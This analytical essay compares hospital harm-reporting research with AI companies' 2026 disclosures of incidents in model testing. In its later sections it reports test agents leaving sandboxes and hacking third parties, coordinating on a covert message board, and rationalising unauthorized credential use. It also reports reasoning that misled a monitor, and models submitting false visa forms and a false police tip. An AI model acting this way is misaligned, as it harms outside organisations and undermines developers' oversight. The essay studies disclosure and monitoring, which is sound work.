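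Small samples are another problem. With 17 of 271 harms reported, the true reporting rate at Linköping could plausibly be from 4 to 10 per cent. Researchers would need about 1,900 harms before the change and another 1,900 after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 4 per cent. At Linköping's rate of harm, that means reading some 6,600 records for each period. Software that searches electronic records could make this practical, as long as the researchers used the same search in both periods.

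A low reporting ratio doesn't by itself show that staff are afraid to report. If fear discourages reporting, reporting should fall after staff are given a reason to be afraid, or differ between otherwise similar places with different rules.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) examined patients who left hospital in October 2008, a month before the 2005 Act's final rule came out, and others who left in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that reporting systems had captured 14 per cent of harms in the earlier group. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals captured 94 of 266 harms in the later group, or 35 per cent. They missed 49 per cent, and the inspectors couldn't classify the rest.

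Much of the rise from 14 to 35 per cent may have come from better searching, because hospitals had most often caught the later harms by reviewing records (54 per cent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 per cent). The rise therefore doesn't show that legal protection made staff more willing to report. Comparing the reporting ratio in states with strong and weak privilege would be a better test.

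### Why staff don't report

The inspectors asked hospitals why they had missed harms. In the 2012 report, staff had not thought of 61 per cent of all harms as reportable, and another 25 per cent were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported on that occasion. In the later study, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, hospitals said that staff did not consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, often because they were known complications or side effects, and could not distinguish another 20 per cent from the patient's illness. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes the missed events to narrow definitions of harm.

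These explanations came from hospitals answering a federal inspector, who was unlikely to hear that nurses were afraid of their managers. Confusion also can't easily explain every gap. Some of the events in the inspectors' earlier sample were "never events", which should not happen at all, such as a death from being given the wrong blood. According to PSNet, a federal patient-safety site, staff had voluntarily reported none of these. PSNet still lists confusion among the likely reasons.

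Fear appears more clearly when researchers ask staff directly. *Incident Reporting Behaviours and Associated Factors among Nurses Working in Gondar University* (Engeda, 2016), a survey at a hospital in Ethiopia, found that 25.4 per cent of nurses reported incidents. Nurses who feared a legal penalty had about one-eleventh the odds of reporting that other nurses had, after adjustment for other factors. For nurses who feared administrative sanctions, the odds were about a quarter of those for other nurses. Nurses trained in reporting had about three times the odds of those without training. The survey covered one hospital at one time, and nurses who hadn't reported may have named fear because it was an acceptable excuse.

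English data suggest a weaker effect. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared hospital trusts' reporting rates in 2011 with a survey of their staff. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, reporting rates correlated with encouragement from the trust (0.26), feedback about changes (0.20) and confidentiality (0.17). Rates were lower where staff thought the trust punished people (−0.18), but perceived punishment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation between trusts. As with any count of reports, a trust with more incidents would also seem more willing to report.

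The English study is less helpful on lawsuits. Its summary associates more reporting with fewer legal claims, but its tables show no statistically significant link between claims and reports overall. They also show higher rates of reported harm at trusts with more claims.

It is harder to tell how much lack of time contributes to under-reporting. In *Patient Safety Culture*, a 2024 study, 82 per cent of nurses had reported nothing for a year. Nurses complained that the form was long and that they had too little time to complete it. Some didn't know the system existed, and others saw no need to report a mistake that had hurt nobody. The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) describes punitive culture as a major deterrent, made worse by lack of feedback, and reports that staff frequently mention workload.

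The biggest reason harm goes unreported is probably that people don't recognise the event as reportable. Among those who do, fear of punishment or legal action seems to matter at least as much as lack of feedback, and somewhat more than lack of time. This ranking is tentative because no study here measured all these causes in the same people.

The conviction of RaDonda Vaught gave nurses a concrete reason to fear prosecution for mistakes. In 2017 Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode the controls on a medicine cabinet and gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* recounts that she admitted the error immediately, though she argued that working conditions had contributed. A jury convicted her in March 2022, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The American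 Hospital Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught* (Begley, 2022) predicted a chilling effect.

Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed nurses about the case for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, whose title quotes one nurse. Interviews can show that nurses were frightened, but a hospital would have to compare its reporting ratio before and after March 2022 to learn whether they reported less.

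### Cameras in the operating theatre

Some hospitals now record operations much as airlines record flights. Surgeons in Toronto developed the best-known system, the OR Black Box. It records video of the room and, in keyhole surgery, the inside of the patient, along with speech and readings such as heart rate. Software blurs faces and alters voices before analysts study the recording. Hospitals commonly delete the original after about 30 days and keep only measurements that don't identify anyone.

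*First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) covered 132 keyhole operations. The typical operation contained 20 technical errors, 8 resulting events such as bleeding, and 138 distracting noises. Most of the errors were slips too small for any surgeon to think of reporting, so a camera can reveal problems that voluntary reports almost never would. But the study relied on consent, so it is weak evidence of how surgeons would talk and work if managers imposed cameras on them.

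Early deletion reassures staff, but a patient who discovers an injury three months after an operation will find that the film no longer exists. A hospital that already expects a lawsuit can't follow its normal deletion schedule, because American courts can penalise a party for destroying relevant evidence. Hospitals may try to protect recordings under the 2005 Act by making them for a patient safety organisation. Judges would then have to decide whether the film is an analysis of care or an original record of it.

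### Audit trails in malpractice suits

Electronic medical records also contain an *audit trail*, a log of who opened a patient's file, when, and what they viewed or changed. Federal privacy rules require hospitals to be able to track this activity, mainly to catch people who look at files without a good reason. Lawyers also use the audit trail to check when doctors wrote their notes. If a note describes an examination at 2 p.m., the audit trail can show that the doctor typed it at midnight, after the patient had collapsed.

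New York courts have ordered hospitals to produce audit trails. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a family wanted to know whether a senior emergency doctor had looked at the patient's file before the patient went home, and the judge ordered the hospital to disclose the file's audit trail. A state appeals court reached a similar result in *Vargas v. Lee* (2019). Hospitals had objected that such requests were speculative searches for evidence, but a plaintiff can't easily say what an audit trail contains without seeing it.

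An audit trail is the closest thing in a hospital to an AI company's interaction log. The hospital keeps it automatically, and the other side in a lawsuit can use it for something other than its original purpose. Staff can't stop the recording, but they can change what they type, or discuss a worry in the corridor instead of writing it in the file. The trail also makes it riskier to hide a mistake by altering the notes afterwards, which gives a doctor some reason to admit the mistake early.

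### The patients' case and open disclosure

Secrecy is hard to defend to patients who were never told about their injuries. TechTarget reports that hospitals had told patients about only one-third of the harms in the inspectors' later sample. Of 48 harms that hospitals had captured and for which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* adds that government rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured harms to outside authorities, and that they had reported 5.

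Consumer groups in Florida asked what hospitals were trying to hide, according to Relias Media's *Is the 'Patients' Right to Know' constitutional?*. During a long court battle over the reach of Amendment 7, the press made its symbol a patient named Mejia, who had lost her arms and legs to an infection after giving birth (Arnold, 2013, *Peer Review Is Threatened, but (P)So What*). A patient in her position needs to know what happened to her, and may also need reports about earlier patients to prove that the hospital knew of a danger and ignored it. The medical record, which the 2005 Act leaves open, can help her learn about her own treatment but not about those earlier cases.

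In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate injuries promptly and explain them to patients without waiting for a lawsuit. Where its care had been at fault, it apologised and offered compensation. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim also took about five months less to resolve.

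The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline. Still, lawsuits did not increase when the hospital admitted its mistakes, contrary to the usual argument for secrecy. The hospital could also afford to compensate people and did so, so a hospital that disclosed errors and then fought every claim could expect a worse result.

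## What AI companies found when they searched their logs in 2026

Hospital researchers found unreported harm by searching patients' records. In the summer of 2026, AI companies began searching their own logs in a similar way and found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Logs had recorded most of these break-ins as they happened, but the companies learned of them days or months later.

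Most of the incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a developer asks a model to break into a practice target to find out how much damage the model could do. The developer switches off some of the model's usual safeguards so that the result reflects its full ability. In most of these tests, the model is not supposed to have internet access.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and datasets. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data while looking for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that reconstructed the episode, often to the minute. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks.

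The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. On 12 May one of them left a note on an internal server, asking other agents for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, and the server became an improvised message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' heavy activity caused a server outage. Staff investigating the outage on 5 July discovered that agents had taken administrator control, so they took the server offline and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the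 next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. By then, two groups of their colleagues had come across it, one in May and the other eight days earlier.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model had carried out the attack, according to the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to look again at the ExploitGym tests. By 20 July they had found stolen credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack,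 which showed that the two companies had been investigating the same event.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

In the first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The notice did not mention the May sighting or the June alert. Hugging Face published its own 23-page account about a week later, and Fortune (2026) reported on it alongside a short update from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the warnings in its August report and conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Axios covered them under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

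The logs also changed the public estimate of the attack's size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused on 7 to 13 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face could not have counted the messages itself because the board was on OpenAI's server.

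OpenAI's logs preserved the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added that the goal was still to find a solution. Engineers need that line to understand what went wrong in training, but it would interest a plaintiff's lawyer just as much.

OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, supported by technical experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. Schwarcz and colleagues had found that this arrangement often leaves a company with little in writing. OpenAI still published a 38-page report, which includes its staff's decision to let the test continue. Readers can't tell what the lawyers advised OpenAI to leave out, but the report contains enough unflattering detail to show that a company can give a candid account even when lawyers are involved.

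### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic began searching its own tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's notice two days earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which staff thought the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. On the first day, staff found suspicious transcripts (logs of individual runs) and stopped all cybersecurity tests. They identified three incidents the next day.

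Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. One model took credentials and data from a real company. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it gathered to enter a security company's database. A third broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

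The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified the testing partner and tried to contact the three victims. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. It published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach the third.

Hugging Face could report its intrusion because its own staff had detected it, but the organisations that Anthropic contacted did not know they had anything to report until Anthropic told them. A confidential hotline or promise of immunity would not have brought those organisations' cases to light at that stage, because nobody knew about them.

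The logs had been available for months, and Anthropic accepted that monitoring them in real time would have exposed the open connection sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews a random 5 per cent of its transcripts and recognises every incident in them, it has a 5 per cent chance of catching an incident that occurred in a single run and about a 19 per cent chance of catching one that spread over four. Two of Anthropic's three incidents occurred in a single run. Such a company has kept the evidence but is unlikely to discover the incident, and in the earlier model people had the least reason to report under those conditions.

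People could not practically read all the logs, since the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. But once Anthropic had decided what to look for, its July review found three incidents in only two days, so the effort of searching can't fully explain why it had not searched before.

Other organisations made disclosures in the same weeks. Axios noted that Meta had also reported a model hacking real systems during a test. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed 10 runs in which agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the news outlet KRDO. Most of the runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest used an OpenAI model. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it found no evidence of real-world harm.

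OpenAI's notice therefore gave Anthropic a specific thing to look for, and gave three victims a chance to learn that someone had broken into their systems. AI companies can share such warnings in a blog post, whereas airlines had no channel for them before the TWA 514 crash. Anything that discourages one company from publishing may also leave incidents undiscovered at others.

### The case that the first search missed

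Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed Claude could have had internet access in them. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked which period, models and types of test that number covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents.

In August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of them showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into a third party's systems in January. Anthropic announced the incident on 9 September, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

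Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents explains the omission. The company had used AI agents to search in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. After finding the January case, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total.
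2. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts for incidents.

The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious or worse. Its design closely resembles the Global Trigger Tool that hospitals use and has the same weakness, since an event that sets off no trigger never reaches the second stage. An AI reviewer may also misjudge a transcript it does read.

Anthropic encountered that second problem when it studied the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend.

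Anthropic changed its view after further tests, in which researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not much change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its written reasoning.

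Anthropic had welcomed a July finding that its newest model stopped an attack after identifying the target as real. Researchers also repeatedly resumed that model from earlier points in the transcript, and it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

A log of a model's reasoning therefore records what the model wrote, which may be a poor guide to why it acted. This can be a problem for anyone who relies on software to read logs. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine written reasoning after a run. They would have caught the other incidents the company analysed in depth but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

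Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The quick notice let two victims begin repairs within days, but it gave the wrong number of incidents and an explanation that the company later withdrew. If regulators or courts treat every such correction as evidence of concealment, companies will have a reason to wait until they are sure, which would delay notice to victims.

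### Visa forms and a false tip

In September OpenAI apologised because one of its agents had hacked an Australian health data portal. Later that month Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That total is hard to compare with Anthropic's four cases, which were the most serious in a much larger set of transcripts. A count can grow from four to thousands if a company starts counting less harmful events as incidents.

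Anthropic's next disclosure concerned false information rather than hacking. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

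A model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was dated 18 July and came from an automated testing process, according to Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026). The police system marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators.

Anthropic discovered the misuse of government systems in late September. It told the Philadelphia police in the week of 5 October and the State Department on 8 October, and published a report on 9 October. The same day, the White House said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately.

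The May application and the July tip came before the September announcement that a search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious. The announcement may be consistent with these incidents, since a fake tip that ends up in a spam folder does less damage than a break-in. Search results also depend on what reviewers look for. A reviewer looking for stolen passwords can easily miss a model filling in a public form, because the website is working as its owners intended and only the content is false.

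The people who received the forms and the tip also had records. The police had the tip and could see that it was worthless, but spam filters don't check whether a message came from an AI company's test. Anthropic had the other half of the evidence. As at Hugging Face, someone had to combine two organisations' records to understand what had happened.

### The delay before discovery and the delay before disclosure

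The table separates the time a company took to learn of each event from the time it then took to tell anyone.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
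| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Week of 5 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

The date in the third column for Hugging Face is the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI had known since early July that agents had taken over one of its own servers.

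Most of the delay came before the companies discovered the incidents. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the Philadelphia tip for about ten weeks. After discovery, OpenAI told the people affected within hours and Anthropic did so within three days in its July case, but notification took at least eight days in the visa forms case. The longer wait in October may reflect a harder investigation or a more cautious company, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

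This pattern suggests that the main obstacle in 2026 was that companies did not look, or did not know what to look for. But the table includes only incidents that a company eventually made public. If another company found a serious incident in its logs and kept it secret, it would not appear here. The figures therefore show that, among incidents that became public, finding them took longer than announcing them, but not that AI companies generally disclose what they find.

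Outsiders also can't easily check the dates in the third column. The police and the State Department know when Anthropic contacted them, and Hugging Face knows when it heard from OpenAI. But the date when someone inside a company first understood what a log contained usually comes from the company itself. A regulator deciding whether the company reported promptly would most want to know that date.

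### Warnings that people saw

Anthropic's July cases fit the idea that nobody had looked for such incidents. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the test environment had an internet connection, so staff had no obvious reason to search for models using it. A hospital-style reporting ratio calculated before the review would have been zero out of three, but it would not have shown whether fear discouraged reporting, because people can't hold back a report about something they haven't noticed.

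A company may also have reason not to look, because disclosing what it finds may expose it to fines, as it did Coors. Anthropic took a similar risk when it searched for incidents that two of the victims had missed and published the results within a week. But it did so only after OpenAI's disclosure had made it likely that journalists and officials would ask every AI company the same question. Anthropic may have searched partly out of conscience and partly because it expected the incidents to come out anyway.

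OpenAI's case is different because people noticed the activity. In May a team saw the message board, and in June responders identified it and let the test continue. The logging and the alert worked, but people misjudged how serious the activity was, and the process for passing their assessment to those who could stop the tests failed.

OpenAI explains that agents' new kinds of behaviour do not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. For example, a researcher may see an agent leaving notes on a server as a curiosity, while a security team may see it as an intrusion. Hospitals gave inspectors a similar explanation for unreported harms. OpenAI's remedy is to define which behaviours staff must escalate, based on severity, and who decides whether to pause a test. It planned to use the same procedure for warnings from automated monitors and from employees.

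Anthropic had a comparable problem in training. By the spring of 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and people had to decide what to do about each task the monitors flagged. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use. Starting in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems and reinstated those only after repairs. Automated log searches will probably add to reviewers' work, because someone still has to judge the results.

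These findings don't show whether staff at either company kept quiet because they were afraid. A researcher who saw agents talking to each other in May might have thought it harmless, been too busy to pursue it, or worried about delaying a colleague's project. Any of these would leave the same gap between what the team saw and what the leaders knew. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response to the early signs.

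Interviews could help separate these explanations. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers an initial eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. So METR can ask employees whether anyone noticed the open connection before July, whom they told, and what they expected to happen if they raised it.

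## Whether investigations after the 2026 disclosures discouraged further ones

When OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their models' break-ins, they also gave regulators and lawyers information to act on. By October both companies faced a US consumer-protection investigation and questions from the European Commission, and OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. New incidents still came to light after these inquiries and the lawsuit began. But the cases are few, and some would have become public whatever the company did, so they aren't enough to show whether the investigations made companies less candid.

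### The American response

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) called this the first major US regulatory action after reports of rogue AI incidents. But Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation was already under way when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, so it did not begin as a reaction to those reports.

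The disclosures may still have influenced what the FTC asked for. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also requested marketing materials and privacy policies. It can act against deceptive conduct, so it could compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers had written to each other. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

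On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. It told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

On 9 October, after Anthropic reported the false visa applications, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders told Curi and colleagues that immediate disclosure was "not optional" and warned against delay. They did not name a penalty for failing to report incidents or offer leniency for reporting them. Hoefer writes that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

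Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and co-chairs the task force. A company that reports an incident to the task force may therefore be informing the head of the agency investigating it. American aviation organisations objected to a similar arrangement in 1975, and the FAA solved the problem by having NASA receive the reports. Michael could include a rule that keeps reports away from the FTC, but the task force made no such promise on 9 October.

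### The European response

Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This was the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Because the questions went to so many companies, they were not a penalty for disclosing something.

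OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The article gives no date, so it isn't clear whether the office heard before the public did. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

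Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

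OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the AI Office about "serious incidents", but Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and caused no serious damage to property or violation of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The Act also exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

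Another developer could respond to OpenAI's experience by reporting nothing until the law is clearer, or by sending a fuller account at the start so that the office has less reason to demand one.

### Lawsuits and a share offering

On 29 September a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Walker quotes the group's claim that the company was "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". The early warnings described in OpenAI's own August report would help anyone trying to prove what the company knew. Walker doesn't say whether the group relied on that report.

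A day earlier, Florida's attorney general had asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging inadequate safety measures. The attorney general cited the Axios story about tens of thousands of possible incidents, some of which the companies had not announced. Evidence about an incident can therefore reach a court even if the company does not disclose it. Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October, but they accused it of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety, so other companies can learn little from that case about the consequences of disclosing a break-in.

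Criminal charges look less likely. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted by itself.

Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic expected it might face claims for product liability, negligence, breaches of consumer protection and failure to warn. The company described these risks in the documents for its planned share offering, which became public on 26 October. Anthropic told investors that the law had not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much it would owe. It also said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

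Anthropic also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives the same day, which Curi thought appeared to confirm the warning. But the warning concerns the company's public position on AI's dangers, not whether officials will treat a company worse for reporting incidents.

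### The order of events

The table sets disclosures of new incidents beside the steps that authorities and plaintiffs took.

| Date in 2026 | New incident made public | Investigation, demand or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 July | | FTC investigation begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI: Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Anthropic: three break-ins | |
| By 26 August | Meta: a model hacked real systems during a test | |
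| 26 August | | News of the Commission's questions to more than 30 companies |
| 9 September | Anthropic: a fourth break-in | |
| September | OpenAI: Australian health data portal | |
| 28–29 September | | Florida seeks an injunction; law group sues OpenAI |
| 30 September | | FTC confirms its investigation |
| 9 October | Anthropic: visa forms and false police tip | White House demands immediate disclosure |
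| 14 October | | FTC demands documents; Euronews reports the EU inquiry |
| 25 October | Anthropic: Georgia voter data | |
| 26 October | | FTC demands testimony |
| By 30 November | Google: three companies hacked | |
| 4 December | | Bloomberg reports planned EU investigations |

The share-offering documents don't appear to contain a new disclosure. The details of the test failures in them match what Anthropic had published in July and September, although Almazora calls the failures previously undisclosed.

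### Did disclosures become rarer?

The table lists five new disclosures in the ten weeks up to 30 September and two or three in the nine weeks after it, depending on when Google's became public. This apparent fall may not be real, because the table covers prominent cases and may be missing others that companies published in November. Curi and colleagues had the opposite impression at the time, writing on 9 October that AI companies' posts about misbehaving models had been increasing for several weeks.

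Even a complete list would probably be too short to show a change. Suppose it contained eight disclosures, with five before the FTC's announcement and three after. If each was equally likely to fall in either period, three or fewer would fall in the later one by chance about 36 per cent of the time. It may also be too early to see a change, because the FTC made its announcement barely two months ago. When the authority had to reveal Danish pilots' reports, the number of reports halved over two years.

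A real fall in disclosures could also mean that companies had fewer incidents to disclose. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already halted some of its training. Fewer tests give models fewer chances to break into systems, just as pilots filed fewer reports in 2020 because there were fewer flights. Wider searches, however, raise the count by turning up old incidents.

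The Georgia disclosure is some evidence that the FTC's demands had not stopped Anthropic from disclosing incidents. Eleven days after receiving them, the company said that Claude had bypassed a paywall and collected voter totals without anyone's permission. The totals were public and identified no individual voters, so the incident was much less serious than the summer's break-ins. But Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public. Companies that do this in the United States must disclose significant risks, and investors can sue if they leave one out. The White House had also just demanded prompt disclosure, so Anthropic had strong reasons to disclose the incident even if the FTC's demands made it more reluctant.

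### Did they come later or with less detail?

Some later disclosures were slower. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about that breach within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack. After discovering the Australian breach, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

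The FTC's announcement can't explain OpenAI's delay over Australia, because the breach became public before the FTC confirmed anything. OpenAI may have known privately that it was under investigation, but it attributed the delay to waiting for its internal inquiry to finish, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings. Google's delay fits a chilling effect better, since the company spoke only when a reporter already had the story. Yet companies kept embarrassing failures quiet long before anyone investigated AI incidents, and Fischer and Presta give no reason for Google's silence.

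Companies' decisions about disclosure may have depended more on what outsiders already knew than on what regulators were doing. Hugging Face had announced its intrusion five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. In Australia, OpenAI knew about the breach before the government did. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic took less than a week in July to publish incidents that two of the victims had not noticed.

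Anthropic's October report took longer. Hoefer notes that the Philadelphia police criticised the roughly two months it took to detect and report the false tip, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so fear of investigators can't explain that part of the delay.

Curi and colleagues observed that Anthropic's October report confirmed the Philadelphia incident but gave no details about the other government agencies involved. Anthropic may have been cautious for legal reasons, or an agency may not have wanted to publicize a weakness. The company did explain the visa applications. It had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real one. Engineers elsewhere could use that explanation to check whether a broken test page might send another model to a live website.

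### Was candour punished?

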